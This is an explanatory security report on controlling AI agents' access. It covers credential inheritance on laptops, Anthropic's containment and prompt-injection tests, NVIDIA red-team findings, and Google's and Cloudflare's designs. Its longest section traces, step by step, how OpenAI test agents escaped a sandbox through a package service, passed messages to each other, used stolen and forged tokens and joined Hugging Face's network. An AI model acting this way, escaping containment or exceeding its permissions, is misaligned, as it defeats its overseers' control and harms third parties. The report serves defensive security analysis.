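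For wider comparisons, they replayed four scripted attacks in a test program. AEGIS detected all of them. Their own versions of a data-leak filter, a file audit and a strict sandbox each detected two, while a tool that analysed each agent's behaviour separately and a simple list of permitted folders detected none. When they switched off AEGIS's specialised checks one at a time, exactly one attack got through each time. One of those checks, a library of known hostile instructions, is off by default, and without it the attack through a compromised tool succeeded.

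The test had four attacks and four specialised checks, and each check was needed against one attack. The results are fair evidence that the checks work as intended, but little evidence of how well they would work against an attack the researchers hadn't thought of.

The evidence on false alarms is also limited. AEGIS raised none during 42 legitimate actions across six workflows, some of them deliberately close to the limits of the profile. If those actions were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% per action, at 95% confidence. Even at a tenth of that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would set off about seven false alarms daily. The researchers say only that they observed no false alarms, not that AEGIS can't produce them.

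AEGIS also relies on the kernel, the monitoring software and the job scheduler. An attacker with full control of a machine could falsify the evidence at its source. Because AEGIS responds after a violation, it doesn't prevent the first harmful step.

The researchers regard the profile as the main limitation, because an action it permits isn't a violation. For example, a planted note could persuade the genetics agent to falsify its results. If the agent still reads the files it should, runs its usual tools and writes to its own output folder, every bundle of evidence matches the profile.

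## Agents running on an organisation's approved computers

A coding agent on a company laptop works under its user's account, much as the genetics agent on the research cluster works under a scientist's. It also shares the user's computer, including the device certificate, network address and open sessions.

### One request from an engineer's laptop

Engineers can install coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex on their own machines. Ping Identity's *What is Agent Privilege?* (2026), the documentation for a product that controls such agents, describes them as acting for the user "with no independent credential".

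Suppose an engineer asks an agent running on an approved company computer why last night's software build failed. The company's proxy, like BeyondCorp's, checks the device, the address and the session on every request.

1. In the morning the engineer signs in to the company's cloud tools with a password and a hardware key. The command-line tool saves a session token in the engineer's home folder.
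2. At eleven the engineer starts the agent. The operating system runs it under the engineer's user account, with the engineer's permissions.
3. The agent needs the build log, so it runs the command-line tool. The tool finds the saved token and uses the laptop's device key, as it would if the engineer had typed the command.
4. The request leaves through the office network.
5. The proxy matches the certificate to a managed, fully patched laptop. The address is the office's, and the session belongs to an engineer who passed a second-factor test that morning. The proxy lets the request through.

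Now suppose the log contains hidden instructions to delete the backups, and the engineer has permission to delete them. The agent runs the same tool again, and steps 3 to 5 go as before. Binding the token to a key on the laptop wouldn't help, because the agent's tools can use that key.

An agent that controls the engineer's own browser inherits sessions even more directly, because it can act on every site where the engineer is still signed in. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warns that an agent could delete a production resource through an engineer's browser or command-line tool. Clinton recommends removing dangerous actions such as "delete" from the list of tools a company gives its agents. This keeps the agent from using a company-provided delete tool, but it may still be able to click a delete button in the engineer's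 browser.

The agent may also find credentials unrelated to its task. Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment* warns that an agent on a workstation can read any credentials available there and act in the user's name with all of the user's access. Teleport has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells an alternative, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also notes that coding agents run tools with the user's permissions, on machines that often hold many secrets.

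OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions that a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, doesn't isolate an agent by itself. What the agent can reach depends on the laptop or server it runs on, and on the credentials and tools it has there.

### Three places to run Claude

Anthropic has tried three ways to limit what an agent inherits from its user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes where each product runs its commands and what went wrong.

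In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container has its own files, which last only for the session, and it cannot access the user's computer.

Claude Code runs on a developer's machine, with access to the files, the command line and the network. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or connected to the network. Anthropic judged this workable because most Claude Code users were developers who could understand the commands they were approving.

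Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic didn't expect them to judge commands. Its code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on the user's computer. The user chooses which folder it can work in. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a session token with fewer rights, and the company can revoke that token without revoking the user's credentials.

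| | Remote container | Developer's machine | Local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Code execution in claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
| Files within reach | Those in the session | Those the developer can read, unless a rule blocks them | The folders the user selects, plus Claude's settings |
| Saved logins on the laptop | Out of reach | Within reach, unless a rule blocks them | Out of reach |
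| The company's device check | Finds no company laptop | Passes | Should fail if the device key stays outside |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace or local files | Relies on the user's judgement | Slower start, and less visible to security software |

The last column's entry for the device check is inferred from the design. If the laptop's device key stays outside the virtual machine with the other credentials, code inside the virtual machine can't use it to prove that a request comes from the laptop. A network check is less likely to block that code's requests, because a virtual machine's traffic usually leaves through the laptop's own connection.

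Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop and local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. While the agent loop was inside, any fault in starting the virtual machine made the whole product unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. Claude's code still runs inside the virtual machine. Local MCP servers are tool programs that users install on their own computers, and some have to communicate with other local programs, such as a database. Requests from these servers come from the user's computer itself, so they would probably pass a device check as any other program's would.

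The virtual machine also hides Claude's activity from the company's endpoint detection software, which monitors a computer for signs of attack. Cowork appears to that software as a single process whose contents it cannot inspect. Anthropic first responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards. By July, Clinton was describing a feed that sends each tool call, with the user's identity, to a company's monitoring system, although Anthropic's formal audit logs still did not cover Cowork.

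### Users who approve almost everything

Claude Code's permission prompts were meant to offset the risks of its access. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of them. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic doesn't report how many approved actions were dangerous.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company's own staff appeared weak at reviewing commands when even simple attempts were made to make a command look relevant to the task. The report suggests that employees had grown less cautious because almost nothing they reviewed was malicious. Most of them also approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

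Anthropic first added a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Inside it, Claude can read files and change those in its workspace without asking, but has no network access by default. Anthropic credits the sandbox with an 84% drop in permission prompts, which is a measure of convenience. The network block also adds protection that doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

Anthropic then added auto mode, in which a second model approves the safer commands. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of "overeager" ones, which go beyond what the user wanted. That is too many for auto mode to be the only barrier, and Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox.

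In an internal exercise in February, a researcher emailed an employee a set of instructions that looked like an ordinary request for help, and the employee gave them to Claude Code. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeated runs.

That result comes from one prompt tried 25 times, so it isn't a general success rate. Claude does much better when an attacker hides instructions in material it reads. On one benchmark, a single attempt of this kind succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. But Anthropic's defences in the model are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. A rule that blocked access to the credentials file or to the outside address would have worked regardless of who wrote the instructions.

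Permission prompts also can't protect a user from code that runs before they appear. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which opening a project could run its code before the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic now delays processing a project's settings until the user agrees.

### Data that left through a permitted destination

Cowork's virtual machine restricted outbound traffic to an allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's service because the product depends on it. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send the user's documents to a stranger's account on that service, because the filter checked which service would receive the data but not whose account. The retailer's firewall rule for Anthropic's shared addresses had the same gap for inbound traffic, since it checked which service a request came from but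 not whose account was using it.

Anthropic fixed the fault by adding a checkpoint inside the virtual machine. The checkpoint passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued for that session. It has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function at that destination. A company that allows a file-sharing site so that its agents can download files may therefore also have allowed them to upload files.

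### Agents that answered anyone on the network

Some agents run on a server and take requests through a chat service, so many people can reach one agent. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested agents of this kind and others over six months. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July, reports that the most common failure was a lack of control over who could use the agent. Multiple agents held individual users' credentials, but any authorised user on the internal network could use them.

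Suppose a finance manager connects such an agent to a mailbox, and a colleague in another department asks it for the salary figures. The colleague is on the office network, so the network check passes. The mail server receives the manager's valid token from the agent's usual address, so its checks pass too. Neither the network check nor the mail server's checks test whether the colleague is allowed to use the manager's agent.

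The red team could often extract the credentials as well and use them elsewhere. An address rule or a token bound to a key could have prevented that use elsewhere, but would not have stopped the agent from acting for colleagues who asked it to.

The team also found that many agents relied on written instructions to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. Testers got around these defences by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. Two other defences worked better. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were "significantly harder to test". Where the server blocked most outbound connections, the testers had to rely on their conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They still sometimes got the agent to reveal secrets that way.

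These findings show that the failures recur, but not how common they are. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many it broke into, and its list of failures comes from the agents that proved exploitable. Most of those agents were connected to chat services, so there is less evidence on coding agents. NVIDIA also lists its own sandbox product, OpenShell, among the remedies.

### Agents on internal servers

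An agent on a company's own server has no laptop to share, but the server is on the approved network and usually has standing permissions. Anthropic's February risk report lists device and network conditions that show how far such rules extend. They cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other sensitive resources:

- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can authenticate to systems containing model weights.
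- Systems reject operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations.
- Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour.

The stated aim of the network rule is to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines. It would not stop an agent already running inside an approved location. Two other controls on the list could hinder that agent. One limits how fast data can leave, which would make sending out several terabytes of weights slow and easier to notice. The other requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights.

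According to the February report, some but not all of the autonomous coding agents run by Anthropic's staff had sandboxes. Employees occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, usually with restricted tools. For more than 90% of employees, a monitoring model reviewed at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands afterwards. This review is closer to a session check than the device and network rules are, because it looks at what the agent did, but it doesn't stop an action in progress.

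Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, still lists the device and network rules among ten controls, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether these two rules have exceptions.

The same account describes an accident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Nobody had noticed these agents until the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because its monitoring covered neither the employee's usage nor the agents. A device or network check would have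 had no basis for blocking the work, since an authorised employee had started it on the company's own cluster. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have standing access to weights or customer data. Internal services must also verify each other's identity before they communicate. A hijacked agent would still pass that check, so Anthropic also uses sandboxes or automatic approval checks for its most autonomous internal agents.

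Permissions can also be hard to limit when agents can ask each other for help. Clinton describes an internal agent that assists with security incidents and could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report, but couldn't change code. In November 2025 Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the new version found the cause of the fault while no human was present, then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, to prepare a repair.

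A person reviewed the repair before it went into production, and Anthropic has since made this kind of cooperation part of its normal process. Each agent had stayed within its own permissions. A company that checked only the first agent's permissions would have concluded that the agent could not start a code change.

### What each remedy costs

One remedy, which OpenAI recommends, is to give the agent its own identity, separate from any employee's. This takes fairly little work for an agent with one fixed job, such as Anthropic's incident assistant. It takes more work for a personal assistant, because much of its usefulness comes from reaching whatever its user can reach. Someone has to grant each of the user's permissions again to the agent's account and keep them up to date. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's, and suggests the answer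 may be a blend.

Ping Identity offers a compromise in which the agent keeps acting for the user, but its requests go through a gateway that adds the credentials, grants access for a limited time and records whether a person or an agent acted. The gateway covers MCP servers, and Ping Identity has a similar control for code repositories. An agent that clicks through the user's browser would use neither.

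Giving an agent its own identity also does little good if the agent can still read its user's credentials and use those instead. Teleport therefore treats isolation as the layer that identity checks depend on.

The second remedy, a separate execution environment, provides that isolation. NVIDIA prefers a full virtual machine to lighter sandboxes that share the laptop's kernel, the core of its operating system, because a flaw in the kernel could let an agent's code escape. The virtual machine adds computing time, but often little compared with the time spent waiting for the model to respond. NVIDIA also advises companies to destroy and rebuild these environments regularly, since secrets and code from earlier tasks build up in them. Each rebuild takes time and discards anything the agent had set up.

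The larger drawback of isolating an agent is that it can't do some tasks. Cowork can now run on Anthropic's servers, but Clinton notes that it still needs the desktop app to use local files, the browser or the screen. An agent that needs the user's signed-in browser can't be fully separated from the user's sessions.

Companies can also keep credentials outside the agent's environment. In Cowork's remote sessions, a proxy adds the credentials for connected services, much as Vercel's firewall does, so a hijacked agent can misuse them but can't copy them. NVIDIA recommends starting each environment with few or no secrets and supplying only what the task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens. Setting this up takes work because many command-line tools expect to find a saved login. If an agent needs another system halfway through a task, it has to stop until someone provides access. OpenAI points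 out that after an incident, the company still has to deal with tokens it has already issued.

Clinton calls limits on outbound traffic the strongest control against hidden instructions, because a hijacked agent then has nowhere to send the data it has taken. The Cowork fault shows that this holds only if an attacker can't use the permitted destinations to receive data. The limits also get in the way of ordinary work, since a coding agent may need to download a software package or read documentation from a site that nobody thought to allow.

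NVIDIA would let the user approve such exceptions, but only one at a time, because an attacker could later exploit a remembered approval. This brings back the permission prompts, which Claude Code's users approved 93% of the time. NVIDIA would keep these prompts rare by allowing routine actions in advance and blocking the most dangerous ones even if the user would approve them.

Stricter controls aren't always safer. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. For example, an engineer who gives up on the company's sandboxed agent may install another one directly on the managed laptop, where it has the engineer's full permissions and passes every device check.

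## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Unlike an agent on an approved laptop, which starts with its user's access, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started with very little access. They ran in a test environment that could reach an internal package service but not the public Internet, and they collected the credentials they needed along the way. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had a network check in front of its source code, and the agents passed it with a stolen key.

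### From the test environment to Hugging Face's code

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work. The agents wanted the answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the following sequence:

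- In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages. On 26 May some of them used a flaw in it to reach the Internet.
- On 4 July heavy use by agents brought Artifactory down. OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator rights, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents reached the Internet through Artifactory again. The next day they took over a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.
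- On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens.
- Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process datasets), joined its internal network and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the intrusion the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

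Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions in five days. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests.

### Tokens that anyone could find

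The 14 tokens were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The agent that found them confirmed that the tokens' accounts had write access, then posted the tokens where other agents could read them. The tokens worked even though the agents had no connection to the owners or the owners' computers.

Neither company describes a device or network check on these tokens. The tokens worked for the agents, which suggests that there was no such check, or at least none that the owners had turned on. A sender-constrained token would have been useless without its owner's private key, and an address allowlist would probably have blocked the agents too. A company can list its own addresses, but Hugging Face would find it hard to impose an allowlist on everyone, because people use the site from home laptops, university clusters and rented servers whose addresses it can't guess.

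Either check would probably have delayed the agents without stopping them. They used their write access to publish a dataset, and a flaw in Hugging Face's processing system then exposed production credentials. The site is open to public sign-up and publishing a dataset is an ordinary use of it, so the agents might have been able to do the same with a new account. This is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't report that they tried, and sign-up checks might have hindered them.

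On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload had also found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. The July tokens were on Hugging Face's own site, so searching public datasets for tokens and revoking any found there might have helped more than adding a new check at sign-in.

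The closest thing to a session check was Hugging Face's anomaly detection, which uses a language model to sort through security signals from across its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this detection revealed the intrusion. By then the agents had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the earlier alerts were slower.

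### The package service as a way out

OpenAI's test containers had no direct Internet connection. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents' network access allowed them only to install packages, through a service that fetched them from public registries and kept copies. The service was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own systems. It needed an Internet connection to fetch packages, and a flaw let agents use it to send other requests.

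On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the Internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory. Each connection looked acceptable on its own, because test containers were supposed to contact Artifactory and Artifactory was supposed to contact outside sites. The AWS query service described earlier raises the same problem, because one machine sends the final request on behalf of another.

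A device check or attestation would have passed the containers. They were OpenAI's own, running where OpenAI had put them.

Removing the shared credential didn't help for long either. Many research workloads had shared one Artifactory credential, which agents had used in June to gain administrator access. When OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July, it removed the credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached an outside website. That afternoon the agents rebuilt their message board through a part of Artifactory that required no login. On 9 July Artifactory issued them anonymous access tokens valid for a year.

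A rule that let Artifactory contact only package registries might have worked better. It would presumably have blocked the first site the agents reached, a bug tracker for an open-source project, but it would not have blocked everything the agents did. They also stored files in someone else's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, which hosts software packages and similar files, and Artifactory fetched material from that account. A package service may well need to reach such a host. If OpenAI's list of allowed sites included it, the list would have the same weakness that Anthropic found in Cowork's, because it would approve the host without checking whose account the agents were using.

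Like Artifactory, the internal service WebCache was an indirect route. Some workloads could read web pages through it, and it applied central rules to what they could fetch. The agents that used six Hugging Face tokens in May sent their write requests through WebCache.

Monitoring raised alarms that could have ended the tests earlier, but nobody stopped the agents in response. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden Internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of the message board.

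OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate about its own system, after it knew what to look for.

### A relay in someone else's container

Modal runs customers' programs in containers on its cloud. One customer had put an application online for CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym. On 9 July, the agents gained full control of the application's container, which Hugging Face describes as a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

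The published accounts differ on whether the application required authentication. OpenAI's report says it required none, and Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters the same in a statement that Willison reproduces. But Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes a weak API key, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's own table of events also mentions agents sharing an API key for the application. Modal says its platform and the isolation between its customers were not compromised.

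Because of the relay, Hugging Face received requests from a cloud company's address. It had little reason to distrust that address, since AI developers often rent such machines, and blocking all of Modal would have shut out legitimate users. This is an inference, because Hugging Face hasn't published its address rules for the services involved. An allowlist on an internal system could have blocked the container, as Okta's blocked the Drift thief, provided it didn't admit all of Modal's addresses.

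Some of these requests carried forged tokens. On 12 July, an agent in the container downloaded a private 731 MB file with a token it had forged using Hugging Face's signing material. Binding tokens to a client's key would probably not have stopped the download, because a forger can write its own key into the token. A network check wouldn't have depended on the signing material, but it may have been impractical if ordinary customers download files from the same service.

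ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* passes on advice to require strong authentication on Internet-facing applications, allow only approved addresses and limit outbound connections. Any of these measures could have kept the agents from using this container, but they had other ways to send requests. They fetched the same 731 MB file through Artifactory that evening, and they also sent requests through public web-testing and screenshot services. They left instructions for the Hugging Face workers they had compromised in a public dataset on Hugging Face. A rule limiting those workers' outbound traffic might have allowed this, since the workers were contacting their own company's site.

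### Membership of the internal network

Hugging Face's code repositories were behind a network check. At 19:32 UTC on 11 July, the agents found a private key for the repositories among the secrets in one of Hugging Face's clusters. Forty-six minutes later, they also took a key for the company's VPN from its cluster secrets. Late on 12 July, they installed the VPN software in the Modal container and enrolled it in Hugging Face's network. Less than two hours later, they had downloaded source code through the connection.

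OpenAI's report confirms that this enrolment let the agents bypass the network protection and obtain data it would otherwise have blocked. The check tested whether a machine belonged to the internal network, but anyone with the VPN key could add a new machine to that network. The agents downloaded the code a little over 29 hours after finding the repository key. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that delay the network check caused.

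Tailscale (2026), the VPN's maker, reports that the agents read a store of 136 keys, including a reusable one for adding automated test machines to the network. The agents copied that key to outside sandboxes and enrolled 181 machines over several days. Each new machine received a label that gave it all the access of a genuine test machine.

The enrolment is well established, but the count is less certain. Accounts based on Hugging Face's detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), disagree about what the number 181 refers to. *Hugging Face Breach*, by the Tailscale competitor NetFoundry, counts 181 machines that the agents added over a few hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes them as enrolled devices that the agents reached. OpenAI names only the Modal container and gives no total.

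Tailscale found no sign that the agents had exploited a flaw in its product, but it accepts that the product should have prevented the enrolment. It recommends replacing reusable keys with workload identity federation, which works like this:

1. A test machine starts in the company's cloud and asks the cloud platform for a short-lived signed statement of its identity.
2. The machine presents the statement to Tailscale.
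3. Tailscale verifies it and gives the machine the access the company has assigned to that workload.

The Modal container couldn't have obtained such a statement by copying a stored key, because none would have existed. A customer can also require one of its own machines to approve each new member, and program that machine to accept test machines only from a particular address range. Either measure should have kept the container out.

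The agents also controlled machines that belonged to Hugging Face. noze reports that they enrolled one at 21:23 on 11 July, more than a day before the container. An address rule might have let that machine enrol. Workload identity might have refused it if Hugging Face had defined its test machines narrowly enough, but agents with administrator rights over a cluster could perhaps have started a machine that fitted the definition. Stricter enrolment would have removed an easy route and might have forced the agents to work from inside Hugging Face, where its monitoring was more likely to detect them.

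Tailscale can also bind a member machine's key to that machine's security hardware, although it turned this off by default on Linux and Windows after problems with some users' hardware. The binding would have made little difference here because it prevents someone from copying an existing member's identity, and the agents created new members.

A session check would have faced a different difficulty. The agents switched off the VPN software's reporting, but Tailscale notes that the machines they connected to can still record the traffic if the customer has turned on flow logs. It doesn't say whether Hugging Face had done so. Even with the logs, the agents' activity could have been hard to distinguish from normal use, because test machines often come and go and routinely download source code. An alert based on where the new machines were running would probably have been more useful than one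 based on what they did.

Global Nerdy's *Would hardened Tailscale have changed the Hugging Face outcome* (2026), which argues NetFoundry's side, objects that a hardened Tailscale would still admit machines on a bearer credential and give each one a map of the network. The first objection is weaker against a statement that expires quickly and comes only from the company's own cloud. The second is about what happens after a machine joins, which no enrolment check can control. Tailscale and NetFoundry both have a commercial interest in the argument, but Global Nerdy concedes that no NetFoundry product would have stopped the sandbox escape or kept the agents from gaining full control of a Hugging Face machine.

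Limits on permissions stopped one agent. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials that identified it as a production machine, but they let it read information only about that machine and the workload running on it. When it tried to list other resources and read stored secrets, the cluster denied the requests. Other agents found a credential that gave them administrator access to several clusters. noze attributes this to a configuration error made years earlier.

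### OpenAI's changes to its network

OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs on 19 July. The next day it blocked the test from running and cut off all outbound traffic from its research containers. It removed Artifactory from that environment, deleted private links to WebCache and required every workload to run inside a small virtual machine. It acknowledged that the stricter controls would slow its research.

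The longer-term design lets research clusters contact only a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the Internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached Internet service that some tasks need. They must also run in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster.

OpenAI is also trying to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries. A firewall gives little protection if an agent behind it can create another entry point. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public entry points into OpenAI's research environment, potentially exposing some internal systems to the Internet.

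Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters will run.

OpenAI argues that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, because capable agents may find a flaw in any single one. Access to Hugging Face's code repositories required both a credential and membership of the network, but these two controls were not independent. The keys to both were among the company's cluster secrets, where the agents found them in less than an hour. If network membership had depended on evidence from the cloud platform, the agents could not have enrolled the Modal container with stolen keys alone.

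The agents could defeat the controls one at a time, however. One agent could get past a control and leave the result on the message board for another to use. On 19 July agents using a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Independent controls protect much less if defenders don't notice the first failure, or if they cancel the stolen tokens but leave the signing key in use. The cached Internet service in OpenAI's new design is also still a shared service that high-risk workloads can reach, so the design's security depends heavily on which requests the service will make for them.

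## Deciding each action: Google's Beyond Zero and Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Valente and Zalewski explain Google's proposal, Beyond Zero, with the example of SalesGenie, a fictional company agent that may read sales reports. An employee prompts the agent, which then tries to open a highly confidential planning document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp, Google's older device-based system, lets the request through because the agent and the employee both have valid certificates from an authorised machine and both may read sales reports. Beyond Zero holds the request until the employee confirms it and the team that owns the document approves it.

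Cloudflare's Agent Access Model addresses the same weakness by giving the agent fewer permissions from the start. An agent sent to summarise sales reports would have permission only to read those reports, so nobody would have to decide whether it had a good reason to open the planning document. Both papers describe designs and report no measurements. Other researchers ran the experiments that bear on the choice between them.

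### How Beyond Zero handles SalesGenie

1. The system looks up the employee, who works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast. The employee's risk score has risen after several recent attempts to open material unrelated to that work.
2. It looks up the document. Normally only the strategy and finance teams use it, and it has the highest confidentiality label because someone could use it for insider trading.
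3. It finds a policy that requires a valid work assignment for data with that label. The employee's assignment doesn't qualify.
4. It issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they want the agent to open the document, then ask the owning team for approval.
5. A slower analysis examines recent activity. If the employee fails the challenges and the analysis finds signs that someone is taking data out, the system cuts off the employee's access.

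The first challenge is meant to stop a hijacked agent. If hidden instructions had told SalesGenie to get the document, the employee would presumably be surprised by the question and say no. The owning team also has to agree, because a dishonest employee would say yes.

The component that makes these decisions, which Google calls a reasoning engine, applies a fixed rule in step 3. AI was used mostly before that, to determine what the document was about and what the employee was supposed to be doing.

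### Facts worked out in advance

Valente and Zalewski call the fixed rules the "floor" and the reasoning engine the "ceiling". The floor applies to every request. The engine adds obstacles when an action is risky or departs from normal behaviour.

A language model would be too slow to consult about every file an agent opens. Valente and Zalewski say the load on Google's systems is tens of millions of concurrent machine actions per second, so Beyond Zero does as much analysis as it can beforehand. AI turns personnel records, organisation charts, project assignments and documents into short facts, such as that an employee is currently working for customers A, B and C only. When a request arrives, the system compares it with these stored facts. A slower analysis looks for patterns over time, such as a person who opens 500% more files than their colleagues. Its findings are also stored as facts,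 so suspicious behaviour in one application can lead to a challenge in another.

For agents, the system can also read prompts, plans and tool calls to compare what the user wanted with what the agent is doing. If an employee asks SalesGenie for last quarter's totals and it starts emailing customer lists, the machine, account and files may all look normal, and only the mismatch with the request would reveal the problem.

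A challenge may require someone to type a reason, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. A containment lasts longer and withdraws some or all of a person's access. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, while others stay in place until the security team has interviewed the person and their manager. Google expects to automate the vast majority of decisions to contain someone.

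Some of these challenges work better against thieves than against misdirected agents. In another of Valente and Zalewski's examples, a system administrator looks up basic questions that any experienced employee could answer, then carries out a burst of operations so fast that an AI agent is probably helping. The system responds by requiring a touch of the security key. This would stop a thief who has only the password, but the touch, like BeyondCorp's tests of presence, proves only that a person is there, so a genuine administrator with a misdirected agent would touch the key and let the agent continue.

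Valente and Zalewski also think a mature engine could waive some checks, such as the security key for someone who arrives at the usual time and place. Waiving checks can leave a company with less protection than it had before, whereas an engine that only adds checks can at worst fail to add one.

It isn't clear how much of the system exists. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Google's announcement of Valente and Zalewski's paper, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write that early internal prototypes and deployments are improving the detection of access abuse, but they give no figures and promise implementation data in later papers. InfoQ's report on the paper quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls it "aspirational" and notes that Google hasn't built all the components.

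### A permission list for each task

Cloudflare treats each run of an agent as a separate task. An administrator writes one template for each kind of job. The template for a reconciliation, for example, might let the agent read three particular tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, the system grants only the permissions that are allowed by the template, the rights of the person who started the run, the rights of the agent service and the data owner's rules. If the template lists three tables and the person may read only two of them, the agent gets only those two.

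Cloudflare calls this maximum the capability ceiling, which is unrelated to Google's "ceiling". The agent can ask for less during the task but never for more.

The agent's credential names the agent, the person it acts for and the task, and it expires no later than the task ends. DPoP or a similar method ties the credential to a private key that the agent's harness holds and the model never receives. Since DPoP doesn't cover the arguments of a tool call, the harness fixes the complete request, including its arguments and recipient, before asking for a decision. It then sends exactly the version the decision covered.

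Cloudflare enforces the permissions in two places. The harness checks each tool call and can distinguish a read from an update. The network layer controls which destinations the agent, and any programs it starts, can connect to. If a bug lets the agent get past the harness, the network layer should still block a forbidden connection. But both depend on the same system for policy and task records, so Cloudflare requires them to refuse requests if that system fails.

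### Permissions that only shrink

A short permission list can still allow a leak. Suppose an agent may read confidential files and email people outside the company. Either action is harmless alone, but together they let the agent send the files out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that checking one call at a time can't detect this, and proposes that once a session has read confidential content, it should be blocked from sending anything outside. *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that training a model to resist hidden instructions doesn't remove the weakness, because the permissions still allow the combination.

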